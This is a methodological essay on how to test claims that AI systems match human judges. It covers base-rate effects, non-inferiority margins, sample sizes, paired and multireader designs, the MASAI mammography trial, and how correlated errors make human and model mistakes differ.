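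A hospital study does provide good evidence, though. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists. They spread the scans over nine months, so the base rate rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and nobody reported noticing. Nine months after that, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in a session of about three hours.

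| | Cancers missed | Healthy scans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work (about 1% positive) | 30% | 20% |
| Test session (50% positive) | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists had missed 15 of the 50 cancers in ordinary work. In the test session, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible. The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

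A stricter threshold may be only part of the explanation. The rates imply that c fell from about +0.16 in ordinary work to −0.28 in the test, but also that d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.79. The rise in d′ could be due to chance, since there were only 50 cancers, or the radiologists may have concentrated better in a quiet session than on a working day. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the base rate. They couldn't have avoided this, because radiologists would notice if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

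Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of images. Which explanation is right matters for a parity claim. A hospital can ask its radiologists to flag more scans, but that won't help much if they weren't paying attention to the scan. If inattention is the main cause, a machine would have an advantage over people in long sessions with few targets because it doesn't get bored, and a short test with targets in half the images wouldn't show that advantage.

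How often each kind of target appears also seems to matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A cancer test could have a realistic overall base rate and still include too many examples of a type that radiologists hardly ever see.

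Unlike some other studies, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. When positive and negative cases are easy to tell apart, a stricter threshold for calling a case positive causes few extra misses.

### When rarity makes people less strict

In some tasks, people's thresholds move the other way. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked them whether each dot was blue. For some of the students, blue dots became gradually rarer after the first 200 dots, and these students began to call dots blue that they would have called purple at the start. The other students' judgments stayed the same.

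The effect persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they paid people to be consistent. It also appeared in more complex judgments. As threatening faces became rarer in a series of 800, people judged more of the neutral ones to be threatening. As unethical studies became rarer among 240 research proposals, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

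Feedback explains much of the conflict between these results and the missed targets. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment online and analyzed the answers of 51 people, who each did the task both with and without feedback. As blue dots fell from 50% to 10% of the total, people called fewer ambiguous dots blue when they got feedback after every dot, but more when they got none. Their ability to tell the colors apart stayed about the same either way.

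Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how seldom they say yes and try to compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and so say yes less.

The loosening effect is less robust than the original seven experiments suggested. When Lyu and colleagues used rounded and bumpy shapes instead of dots, the effect disappeared for people who had first done the version with feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying cancer cells, in which withholding feedback removed the usual strictness but didn't make people reliably looser than before. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025) cites findings that the effect depends on social context.

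The base rate could affect parity claims about subjective tasks, where people's votes are the reference standard. Moderators who label messages during a wave of abuse may call a sarcastic remark harmless, then call the same remark abusive in a quiet month. A system that matched their first labels would then seem to have become too lenient, even though the messages had not changed.

### What a balanced test does to the human score

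Suppose a machine finds 80% of the cancers in Evans and colleagues' set and flags 20% of the healthy scans. In the test session, the radiologists found 88% and flagged 27%, which implies slightly better discrimination than the machine's (a d′ of 1.79 compared with 1.68). In ordinary work, they flagged 20% of healthy scans, the same as the machine, but found only 70% of the cancers, so the machine would find ten more of every 100 cancers. A developer who used only the test session would conclude that the machine wasn't quite good enough, even though it might do better than the radiologists do in ordinary work.

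A balanced test can also be unfair to people, because it records more false alarms than they would give in ordinary work. Among 1,000 women of whom 10 have cancer, the radiologists' test rates would produce 1.2 misses and 267 false alarms, and their rates in ordinary work would produce 3 misses and 198 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, their errors are equivalent to 291 false alarms at the test rates and 258 at the working rates, so the test overstates the harm. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the totals are 387 and 498, so the test understates it.

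The break-even point is a ratio of about 39. These figures are only a rough guide, because the set included cancers that radiologists had overlooked once before and because the difference in false alarms may be due to chance. They still show that a stricter threshold for rare targets isn't always a failing. Evans and colleagues similarly say that caution about reporting rare events is usually sensible but may be harmful in cancer screening.

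Hiding known cases in ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did, gives a fairer human score. It is slow, and the hospital must ensure that no invented patient gets an official report. Testers can instead use the verdicts people gave when they first saw the cases, although the reference standard may then be weak for patients whom everyone cleared. If a balanced test is the only option, testers should at least report the human hit rate and false-alarm rate separately, along with the test's base rate, so that readers can recalculate the results for the real base rate.

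### Telling a language model the base rate

A conventional AI system with a fixed cut-off has the same hit rate whether positives are common or rare, provided the cases are otherwise alike. A language model can take the base rate into account if the prompt includes it, so it might adjust its own threshold. Laubrock tested this in November 2026 with six open-weight models and the human- and AI-written German texts. The prompt gave the share of AI-written texts in the study as about 20%, 50% or 80%.

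Raising the base rate of AI text from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1 to 4 into 4 to 1, a factor of 16. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model gives for "AI" over "human" should also rise by a factor of 16 for every text. On the logarithmic scale that Laubrock used, that is a shift of ln 16, or about 2.77.

| | Shift in log-odds | Factor by which the odds rose |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 2.77 | 16 |
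| Six base models | 0.18 to 1.40 | 1.2 to 4 |
| Five of the six post-trained models | 3.67 to 10.93 | 39 to about 56,000 |
| The other post-trained model (OLMo 3 Think) | 1.21 | 3.4 |

The base models adjusted too little for the stated share of AI-written texts. After post-training as assistants, five of the six adjusted too much. In the most extreme case, if the model's odds were a thousand to one against a text being AI-written at the lower share, they would be more than fifty to one in favor at the higher share.

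The order in which the prompt gave the shares of AI and human texts also changed the size of the shift. Laubrock's original prompt gave the AI share first. When the human share came first, the shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 for the post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B and from 5.39 to 4.37 for the post-trained version of OLMo 2. Both smaller shifts were still well above 2.77.

Part of the overreaction may arise just because the post-trained models gave more extreme odds in general, which also made their answers differ more from one text to another. Relative to those differences, the stated base rate gained weight in five of the six models with the original wording, but in only one of the three that Laubrock retested with the other wording. Laubrock also treats the 2.77 as a point of reference rather than a rule that every sensible judge must follow, since a judge may have reason to doubt a stated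 base rate. The models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may handle base rates better.

Changing the stated share mostly moved the criterion, as signal detection theory predicts. It also changed d′ by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction. In a third of the comparisons, the criterion didn't move at all because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares.

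Leaving the base rate out of the prompt and applying it afterwards is safer. If a system's probabilities are accurate on a balanced test, a user can convert each one to odds and multiply by p/(1 − p), where p is the real base rate. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 99 at a base rate of 1%, or about 8%. Someone who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm should flag any case above 4.8%, so they should still flag this one. A balanced-test probability of 80% would become 3.9%, which is too low to flag.

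## Testing whether the gap is small enough

If a system judges 200 cases, a group of people judges another 200, and both get 85% right, the difference is zero and therefore not statistically significant. But the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15/200), or 3.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +7 points. The system could still be seven points worse than the people, which would mean almost 50% more mistakes.

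With only 20 cases each, the interval would be ±22 points. A smaller test therefore makes it easier to meet Hassan and colleagues' definition of parity in translation, which is no significant difference. The p-values for ForecastBench's leading systems have the same weakness. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, points out that a larger study doesn't fully solve the problem, because one can always blame a non-significant result on poor precision.

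### Superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority

*Through the looking glass*, an introduction to non-inferiority trials, explains that showing two methods are exactly equal would take an infinite sample. A finite test can only show that the gap between them is smaller than a stated margin. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft written for drug trials, defines three tests by where the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies. The whole interval must be above zero for superiority, above minus the margin for non-inferiority, and between minus and plus the margin for equivalence.

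With a margin of five points, some possible results are:

| Interval for the system's accuracy minus people's | Superior | Non-inferior | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 to +7 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| −2 to +8 | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |
| −3 to +4 | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
| −4 to −1 | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
| +1 to +9 | Yes | Yes | Not shown |

The fourth system is significantly worse than people and still passes, because the gap is almost certainly less than five points. The same thing happened in *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, which used a margin of ten points to check whether 12 AI models did equally well in both languages. All 12 passed, although four had significant gaps of up to 4.8 points.

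Most parity claims need only non-inferiority, since few people would object to a system that finds more cancers without raising more false alarms. Equivalence matters when a system is supposed to stand in for people, as in a simulated opinion survey, where reacting too strongly is as wrong as reacting too weakly.

The drug agency's 95% interval gives a 2.5% chance of passing a treatment that is worse by exactly the margin. Many AI studies use a 90% interval, which doubles that chance to 5%.

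### Choosing the margin

The people who would be harmed by the system's mistakes, or have to answer for them, should choose the margin. A developer who wants to sell the system is badly placed to choose it. Axelsson suggests asking for the smallest difference that would make someone reject the new method and keep the old one. The European Medicines Agency wants a clinical justification for the margin and recommends consulting experts or patients' representatives.

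Testers should also fix the margin before they see any results, because the choice can change how many models pass. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared eight models with people on how homeowners and renters differ in their reactions to affordable housing nearby. One model passed with the margin chosen in advance, which was 0.20 points on the scale of support. None would have passed at 0.10, and two would have passed at 0.25.

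Developers often state no margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, checked 16 claims that a compressed AI model (a smaller, cheaper version) was equivalent to the original. None of the claims had a numerical margin set beforehand, and five were reported with too little information to assess numerically.

Another option is to report the smallest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the example with 200 cases, that margin would be seven points. Readers still have to decide how much loss they would accept, but they can then compare that loss with the reported margin.

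The drug agency says it is bad practice to choose a wider margin just because a trial of practical size can't exclude an important loss. It also rejects wider margins based on advantages that a treatment is only assumed to have. Axelsson is more permissive and would let the new method's advantages influence how much loss is acceptable. For AI systems, the advantage is usually lower cost or less work for people. The stricter rule seems better when patients would suffer the loss and a hospital would get the savings.

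A margin for accuracy doesn't limit any particular kind of mistake. In the prostate study, the margin was five points of agreement with the diagnosis. Among 100 men of whom 30 have cancer, a system that missed four more cancers than the radiologists would lose only four points, but its hit rate would fall from 90% to 77%. Where misses are much worse than false alarms, the hit rate needs its own margin. (ALTRA-TEST's margin, which depends on how much people disagree, doesn't reflect the harm of a wrong label either.)

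Small permitted losses can also add up. If people score 90% and three successive systems each score four points less than the one before, each could pass against its predecessor with a five-point margin, but the last would score 78%. Axelsson warns of this drift in medicine. Testers can prevent it by comparing each new system directly with people.

Careless testing makes a system more likely to pass this kind of test, but usually less likely to pass a superiority test. Suppose that a system is six points less accurate than people on yes-or-no questions, but a random 10% of the answer key is wrong. Each wrong label reverses how an answer is scored, which shrinks the measured gap by a fifth, to 4.8 points. The system should fail a test with a five-point margin, but it would pass if the test were large enough.

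### How many cases a test needs

When the system and the people judge different cases, a non-inferiority test needs roughly this many on each side:

n = 2p(1 − p) × (z_α + z_β)² / m²

Here p is the accuracy expected of both the system and people, and m is the margin. z_α is 1.645 for a 5% chance of passing a system that is worse by exactly the margin, or 1.96 for a 2.5% chance. z_β is 0.84 for an 80% chance (80% power) of passing a system that is as good as people. At 85% accuracy, ruling out a two-point loss takes about 3,940 cases per side (0.255 × 6.18/0.0004).

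| Margin | Cases per side (5% chance) | Cases per side (2.5% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 15,770 | 20,020 |
| 2 points | 3,940 | 5,000 |
| 5 points | 630 | 800 |
| 10 points | 160 | 200 |

The test with 200 cases on each side was therefore large enough only for a ten-point margin. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

These figures assume that the true gap is zero. If the system is one point worse than people, the gap is only one point short of the two-point margin, so the test needs about 15,800 cases per side. If the system is one point better, about 1,750 are enough.

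Equivalence takes more cases than non-inferiority because the test can fail in either direction. Singh uses the same formula for both, but if the true gap is zero, the resulting sample size gives an equivalence test only about 60% power. Reaching 80% power with the two-point margin takes about 5,460 cases per side.

### Why the same cases should go to both

The numbers fall if the system and the people judge the same cases. Imagine that one person and a system both judge 200 cases, with these results:

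| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 160 | 10 |
| System wrong | 10 | 20 |

Each is right on 170 cases, or 85%. The 160 cases that both got right and the 20 that both got wrong don't affect the difference, so all the uncertainty comes from the 20 cases that only one got right. The 95% interval is now about ±4.4 points instead of ±7, even though the test uses 200 cases in total rather than 400.

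In a paired design, both sides judge the same cases, and the share of cases on which only one side is right replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula for the number of cases. Here that share is 10%, so ruling out a two-point loss takes about 1,550 cases. If the two sides' errors were unrelated, the share would be 25.5% and the test would need 3,940 cases. Pairing would still halve the total number of cases, because each case would be used for both sides.

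*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the gain in precision "free". The gain depends mainly on both judges finding some of the same questions easy and others hard, and less on the test's overall difficulty. When Singh's typical compressed model was compared with its original, only one of the two was right on 4.8% of questions in GPQA, a hard science test, and on 14% in MMLU, a broader and easier one. For a two-point margin, a test therefore needs about 750 questions with GPQA and about 2,160 with MMLU.

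The gain from pairing can be small. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) tested models on original and altered versions of the same images. Pairing cut the standard error by about 40% for digital corruptions, but by less than 10% for the most extreme recaptured images.

People and machines often make different mistakes, so a paired analysis may narrow the interval less when comparing a person with a model than when comparing two similar models. In the ImageNet comparison, GoogLeNet and the more practiced annotator labeled the same 1,500 images, and on 118 images one was wrong and the other was right. GoogLeNet's error rate was 1.7 percentage points higher, with a paired interval of about 0.3 to 3.2 points. An unpaired interval would have been only slightly wider, at about 0.0 to 3.4 points.

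Testers also need to decide what counts as one case. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns against treating related observations as independent. Four X-ray images of the same woman are closer to one case than to four. In the Boston emergency study, o1 and the physicians gave diagnoses at three stages for 76 patients. This makes 228 lists of diagnoses but only 76 independent cases. A simple solution is to calculate one score per patient and analyze those scores.

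### Readers are a sample too

The uncertainty discussed so far comes only from the cases. A claim about radiologists in general also depends on which radiologists took part, and adding more cases can't compensate for having too few radiologists.

Suppose that radiologists' true accuracies have a standard deviation of six points, and that four radiologists read so many scans that we know exactly how accurate each one is. Their average still has a standard error of 6/√4, or three points, as an estimate of the average for all radiologists. With the usual correction for such a small sample, the 95% interval is about ±9.5 points. More scans wouldn't narrow it, so a study of these four couldn't show that a system is within five points of radiologists in general. With 68 radiologists, the interval would be about ±1.5 points.

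Medical imaging researchers use multireader multicase designs to account for how much results vary between readers and between cases. Usually every reader judges every case. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) explains that the analysis can treat the readers, the cases, or both as a sample from a larger group. The result applies to new patients only if the cases are treated as a sample, and to other readers only if the readers are. A claim that a system reads scans as well as radiologists do covers both new patients and other readers, so the analysis needs to treat both cases and readers as samples.

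Hillis and Schartz give an example based on a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta, the main artery from the heart, on two kinds of MRI. To detect a difference of 0.05 in AUC with 80% power, a similar study would need 170 patients with six readers or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would be too few. They recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general, but the Boston study had two.

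Small panels have been common. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a 2014 review of 51 studies, found a median of six readers per study.

A recent study of pancreatic cancer was much larger. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025) compared an AI system working alone with 68 radiologists from 12 countries on CT scans of 391 patients, 144 of whom had cancer. The researchers had set a margin of 0.05 in AUC beforehand and planned to test superiority only if the system proved non-inferior. It passed both tests, with an AUC of 0.92 compared with 0.88 for the radiologists. (Testing in a fixed order like this needs no correction for doing two tests, because the second takes place only if the first succeeds.)

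The difference between the AI and the radiologists was significant (p = 0.001), even though their separate intervals, 0.89 to 0.94 for the AI and 0.85 to 0.91 for the radiologists, overlap. Both sides judged the same scans, so much of the uncertainty was shared and canceled out in the comparison.

This is good evidence that the system beats an average radiologist under the test's conditions. Hunsaker, Osta and Virostko (2026), in *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer*, note that those conditions were unusual. The radiologists didn't have the patients' medical histories, earlier scans or laboratory results, and they couldn't consult colleagues. Only 6% of the tumors were at the earliest stage, when finding them would help most. Adding more radiologists to the test wouldn't fix either problem.

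### Errors too rare to appear in the test

A system can pass a test of average accuracy and still make an occasional disastrous mistake. Suppose it makes no such mistake in 300 cases. If its true rate of disastrous mistakes were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower ones. At a rate of 1%, a service that handles 100,000 cases a year would make 1,000 disastrous mistakes.

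The general rule is that no errors in n cases leaves an upper limit of about 3/n:

| Cases without a grave error | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Only cases in which the error could have happened count toward the sample size. If the grave error is missing a cancer, and 30 of 300 patients have cancer, then a test with no misses is still consistent with a miss rate of nearly 10%. The cases must also be a random sample of those the system will handle. Testers who search for failures may find dangerous ones sooner, but they can't estimate from the search how often those failures will occur in use.

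People make grave errors too, so claiming parity requires measuring their rate as well. Comparing two very low rates takes even more cases. If people and the system both make a grave error once in 1,000 cases, showing that the system's rate is less than double theirs would take roughly 12,000 cases for each. Few tests are that large. A developer with a smaller test should report the upper limit on the system's rate instead of claiming parity on grave errors.

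### Hundreds of systems and one human score

Public leaderboards may compare hundreds of systems with the same human score. If 500 systems were all exactly as good as people, 12 or 13 would be expected to pass a superiority test by chance at a 2.5% error rate. The same number would be expected to pass a non-inferiority test at that error rate if all 500 were worse than people by exactly the margin.

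The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict but protects equally well against any false pass. It compares the smallest p-value with the error rate divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with the error rate divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. With three systems, p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and an error rate of 5%, Bonferroni's limit is 0.017 for each system, so only the first passes. Holm's limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pass. *NOLLI* used Holm's correction for its 12 models.

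If parity means "no significant difference", correcting for multiple tests makes parity easier to claim, when it should make it harder. In the example with 200 cases on each side, a gap of about seven points is significant in a single test. After Bonferroni's correction for 500 tests, the gap would have to be about 14 points to be significant. A system 13 points behind people would then count as "at parity" because many other systems had entered.

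Because all the systems are compared with the same human score, they all benefit if the people happened to do badly. A correction for multiple comparisons can keep the chance of any false pass at 5%, but when one system passes wrongly, many others may too. More human data would improve every comparison on the leaderboard.

The top score is also likely to be partly luck. If 100 systems all had a true accuracy of 85% and each judged a different set of 200 cases, the best would score about 91% on average. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) warns that leaderboards without standard errors or confidence intervals can lead readers to treat every difference in score as meaningful. Evaluators should retest the top system on new cases, with the margin set in advance, before anyone announces that it has matched people.

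### The MASAI mammography trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, applied a non-inferiority test to patient outcomes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported the main result. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

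Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the AI-supported method in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. An AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or more the system also marked suspicious areas. In an analysis of the first 80,033 women, the method reduced the number of readings by 44%.

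The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening didn't detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The margin allowed a rate up to 20% higher with AI, a ratio of 1.20. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the numbers of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

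| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior. But the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial didn't show that AI-supported screening was superior (p = 0.41). Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the women in the trial, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

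The MASAI trial passed narrowly. According to a standard approximation that reproduces the published interval, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end above the 1.20 limit. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the upper end would have been about 1.33 and the trial would have failed. To have an 80% chance of passing when the two methods are equally good, a trial would need about 470 interval cancers in each group, more than five times as many as MASAI had.

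The 20% margin is debatable. At the standard group's rate, it allows about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. Lång and colleagues chose it with the radiologists' workload in mind. Axelsson accepts this kind of trade-off, while the European Medicines Agency rejects it for drugs in its draft. Lång and colleagues did set the margin in advance, and the workload did fall.

The hit rate was significantly higher with AI (p = 0.031), but the rate of interval cancers wasn't significantly lower. Both can be true because the hit rate also depends on how many cancers screening finds. The published figures imply that screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group (about 338 versus 262), while that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the improvement in the hit rate therefore came from the extra cancers found at screening.

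Some of those extra cancers would probably have appeared later in the standard group, after the follow-up ended. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them would raise the hit rate without helping the patient. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up could show how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm.

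MASAI tested radiologists supported by AI, so it can't show that the AI reads mammograms as well as radiologists do. In both groups, at least one radiologist read each mammogram, so a radiologist could correct the system's mistakes or overlook a cancer that it had marked. All 16 radiologists worked at the same hospital unit, and 14 of them had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. A clinic with less experienced staff might get different results from the same software.

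## Comparing which cases each gets wrong

Suppose that a person and a system judge the same 100 cases, and each gets 90 right. They might fail on the same ten cases, on completely different ones, or on something in between:

| | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ten errors | 90 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Half the errors shared | 85 | 10 | 5 | 0.44 |
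| Unrelated errors | 81 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| No errors shared | 80 | 20 | 0 | −0.11 |

The measure in the last column comes from *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), which applies Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance between annotators, to whether each answer is right instead of to the answers themselves. Two judges agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. Judges who are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of cases by chance. In the second row they agree on 90%, so κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that for two equally accurate judges, κ equals the share of answers one would have to copy from the other to produce the same overlap, if it answered the rest independently.

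For GoogLeNet and the more practiced annotator in the ImageNet contest, κ is about 0.30. κ depends only on whether each answer was right or wrong, so a person who mistakes a wolf for a dog counts as agreeing with a system that mistakes it for a truck.

### People and image classifiers

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 image classifiers of the kind that was standard at the time. Both sorted pictures into 16 categories, such as car or chair, and the people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The hardest set combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On these pictures, the average κ was 0.33 between two people and 0.07, barely above chance, between a person and the widely used network ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, also had a κ of 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with ResNet-50. The highest κ in the study, 0.79,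 was between two networks from different families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18.

Part of the gap between people and networks comes from differences in accuracy. On silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time and networks 54%. A person and a network with those scores must disagree on at least 21% of cases, so their κ can't exceed 0.56, even if the network misses every case the person misses. People are closer to one another in accuracy, so their κ can be higher.

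Earlier studies, including the one that introduced the LAION-C set of distorted images, reported κ without confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues added intervals to a later comparison of people with 52 networks. People were still more consistent with one another than with the networks, which was the main finding, but the intervals of neighboring networks in the ranking all overlapped, so many finer comparisons haven't held up.

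Newer systems are somewhat closer to people. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned the image generator Imagen into a classifier by checking which label best helped it reconstruct a picture. Across 17 sets of altered images, its κ with people was 0.31, compared with 0.21 for a ResNet-50, but κ between two people was still substantially higher.

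A system can also be more accurate than people and still make different mistakes. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 classifiers with crowdworkers on small photographs. The classifiers scored 84.5% to 90.0%, and the crowdworkers about 82%. The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as one another, even after training on different people's labels, and the crowdworkers did better than the classifiers on pictures where the classifiers were unsure. *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared networks with 63 people at reading charts. The networks were usually more accurate, but they agreed with people less than with one another.

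Those were all image classifiers, and language models may share more of people's difficulties. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test on Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human attempts had failed. The researchers examined these puzzles and found no single explanation for its success.

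### Second opinions and unexpected errors

A second judge can catch only the errors it doesn't share with the first. In the first table, the system could catch none of the person's ten errors in the top row, five in the second, nine in the third and all ten in the last. Someone would also have to settle the cases on which the two disagreed, which rise from none in the top row to 20 in the last.

Most disagreements may be unimportant. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes software that compared 25,104 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports and found 5,289 discrepancies. A radiologist working for the vendor's service sent 47 of them to the hospitals, whose own radiologists confirmed 35 as clinically relevant misses, including 25 lung nodules and six collapsed lungs. That is about 150 discrepancies for each confirmed miss. The hospitals' radiologists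 didn't review the other discrepancies, so the true number of misses could be higher.

Unfamiliar errors are also harder to plan for. A supervisor who knows the work can guess which cases a tired colleague will get wrong, but may not be able to do the same for a machine. In Liu and colleagues' study, the classifiers' accuracy fell steeply on pictures that were hard for other classifiers, while people's accuracy hardly changed. The classifiers also did worse on pictures that were hard for people, so double-checking the difficult-looking pictures would catch some of their errors, but would miss those on pictures that look easy to a person.

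Models have a similar problem predicting people's errors. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that larger models increasingly agreed with one another about which exam questions were hard, but their consensus differed systematically from students' actual performance.

### How bad the errors are

Equal numbers of errors can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose that a person and a system each make ten errors in 100 cases, and that a serious error is ten times as bad as a minor one:

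| | Minor errors | Serious errors | Grave errors | Total harm if a grave error counts as 15 | Total harm if it counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 8 | 2 | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| System | 9 | 0 | 1 | 24 | 109 |

The system does less harm at the first weight and almost four times as much at the second. They tie when a grave error is 19 times as bad as a minor one. As with misses and false alarms, people who can't agree on an exact weight may still agree on whether it is above or below 19. One grave error is weak evidence about how often such errors happen, so testers should read that case closely instead of relying on the total.

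### Errors concentrated in one group

An average can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients belong to one group and 100 to another. Doctors misdiagnose 10% of each group, for a total of 100 errors. A system misdiagnoses 8% of the larger group and 28% of the smaller one, also for a total of 100 errors (72 and 28). Its overall error rate matches the doctors', but patients in the smaller group are nearly three times as likely to get a wrong diagnosis from it as from a doctor.

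Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared CheXzero, an AI model that reads chest X-rays, with three radiologists on 666 images. CheXzero detected three conditions about as well as the radiologists or better, with AUCs from 0.92 to 0.94, but its miss rates differed more between men and women, between age groups, and between Black and white patients than theirs did. In a much larger collection from Boston, it wrongly cleared women aged 18 to 40 about 20 percentage points more often than women over 80. It also missed disease in Black women more often than the averages for women or for Black patients would suggest. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a review, describes the same compounding effect in earlier chest X-ray classifiers.

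In the Boston images, the groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms. A model would produce this pattern if it gave some groups lower scores but used the same cut-off for everyone. Part of the gap may therefore come from where the cut-off falls in each group's scores, rather than from the model being worse at telling diseased from healthy patients in some groups. That would make the gap easier to fix, but no less harmful until it is fixed.

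The comparison with radiologists is less certain for small groups, so the direction of the result is more believable than its exact size. The 666 test images came from a collection in which about 5% of images show Black patients. If the test images had the same mix, only about 36 showed Black patients, and even fewer showed Black patients with any particular condition.

### From one judge to many

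In a hospital with 20 radiologists, each has somewhat different weaknesses. If the hospital replaces them with one system, every patient is exposed to the same weaknesses. This difference matters most when people rely on several judges to correct one another.

If three judges each have a 10% error rate and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong when any two of them are wrong or all three are:

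3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Three copies of one model that always err together are still wrong 10% of the time. Real panels fall somewhere in between, and a common way to describe them is by their effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which equals κ when the judges are equally accurate. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The task was to classify whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the panel had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, effective votes. At that correlation, no number of similar models would provide more than 2.6 effective votes.

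All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been unrelated, about 0.02% would have been wrong. On the same items, ten people's labels were equivalent to about six independent votes, though this is a rough estimate because Kohli drew the labels from a pool instead of following ten individuals. The answer key was also a majority vote of people from that pool, which may have favored the human labels.

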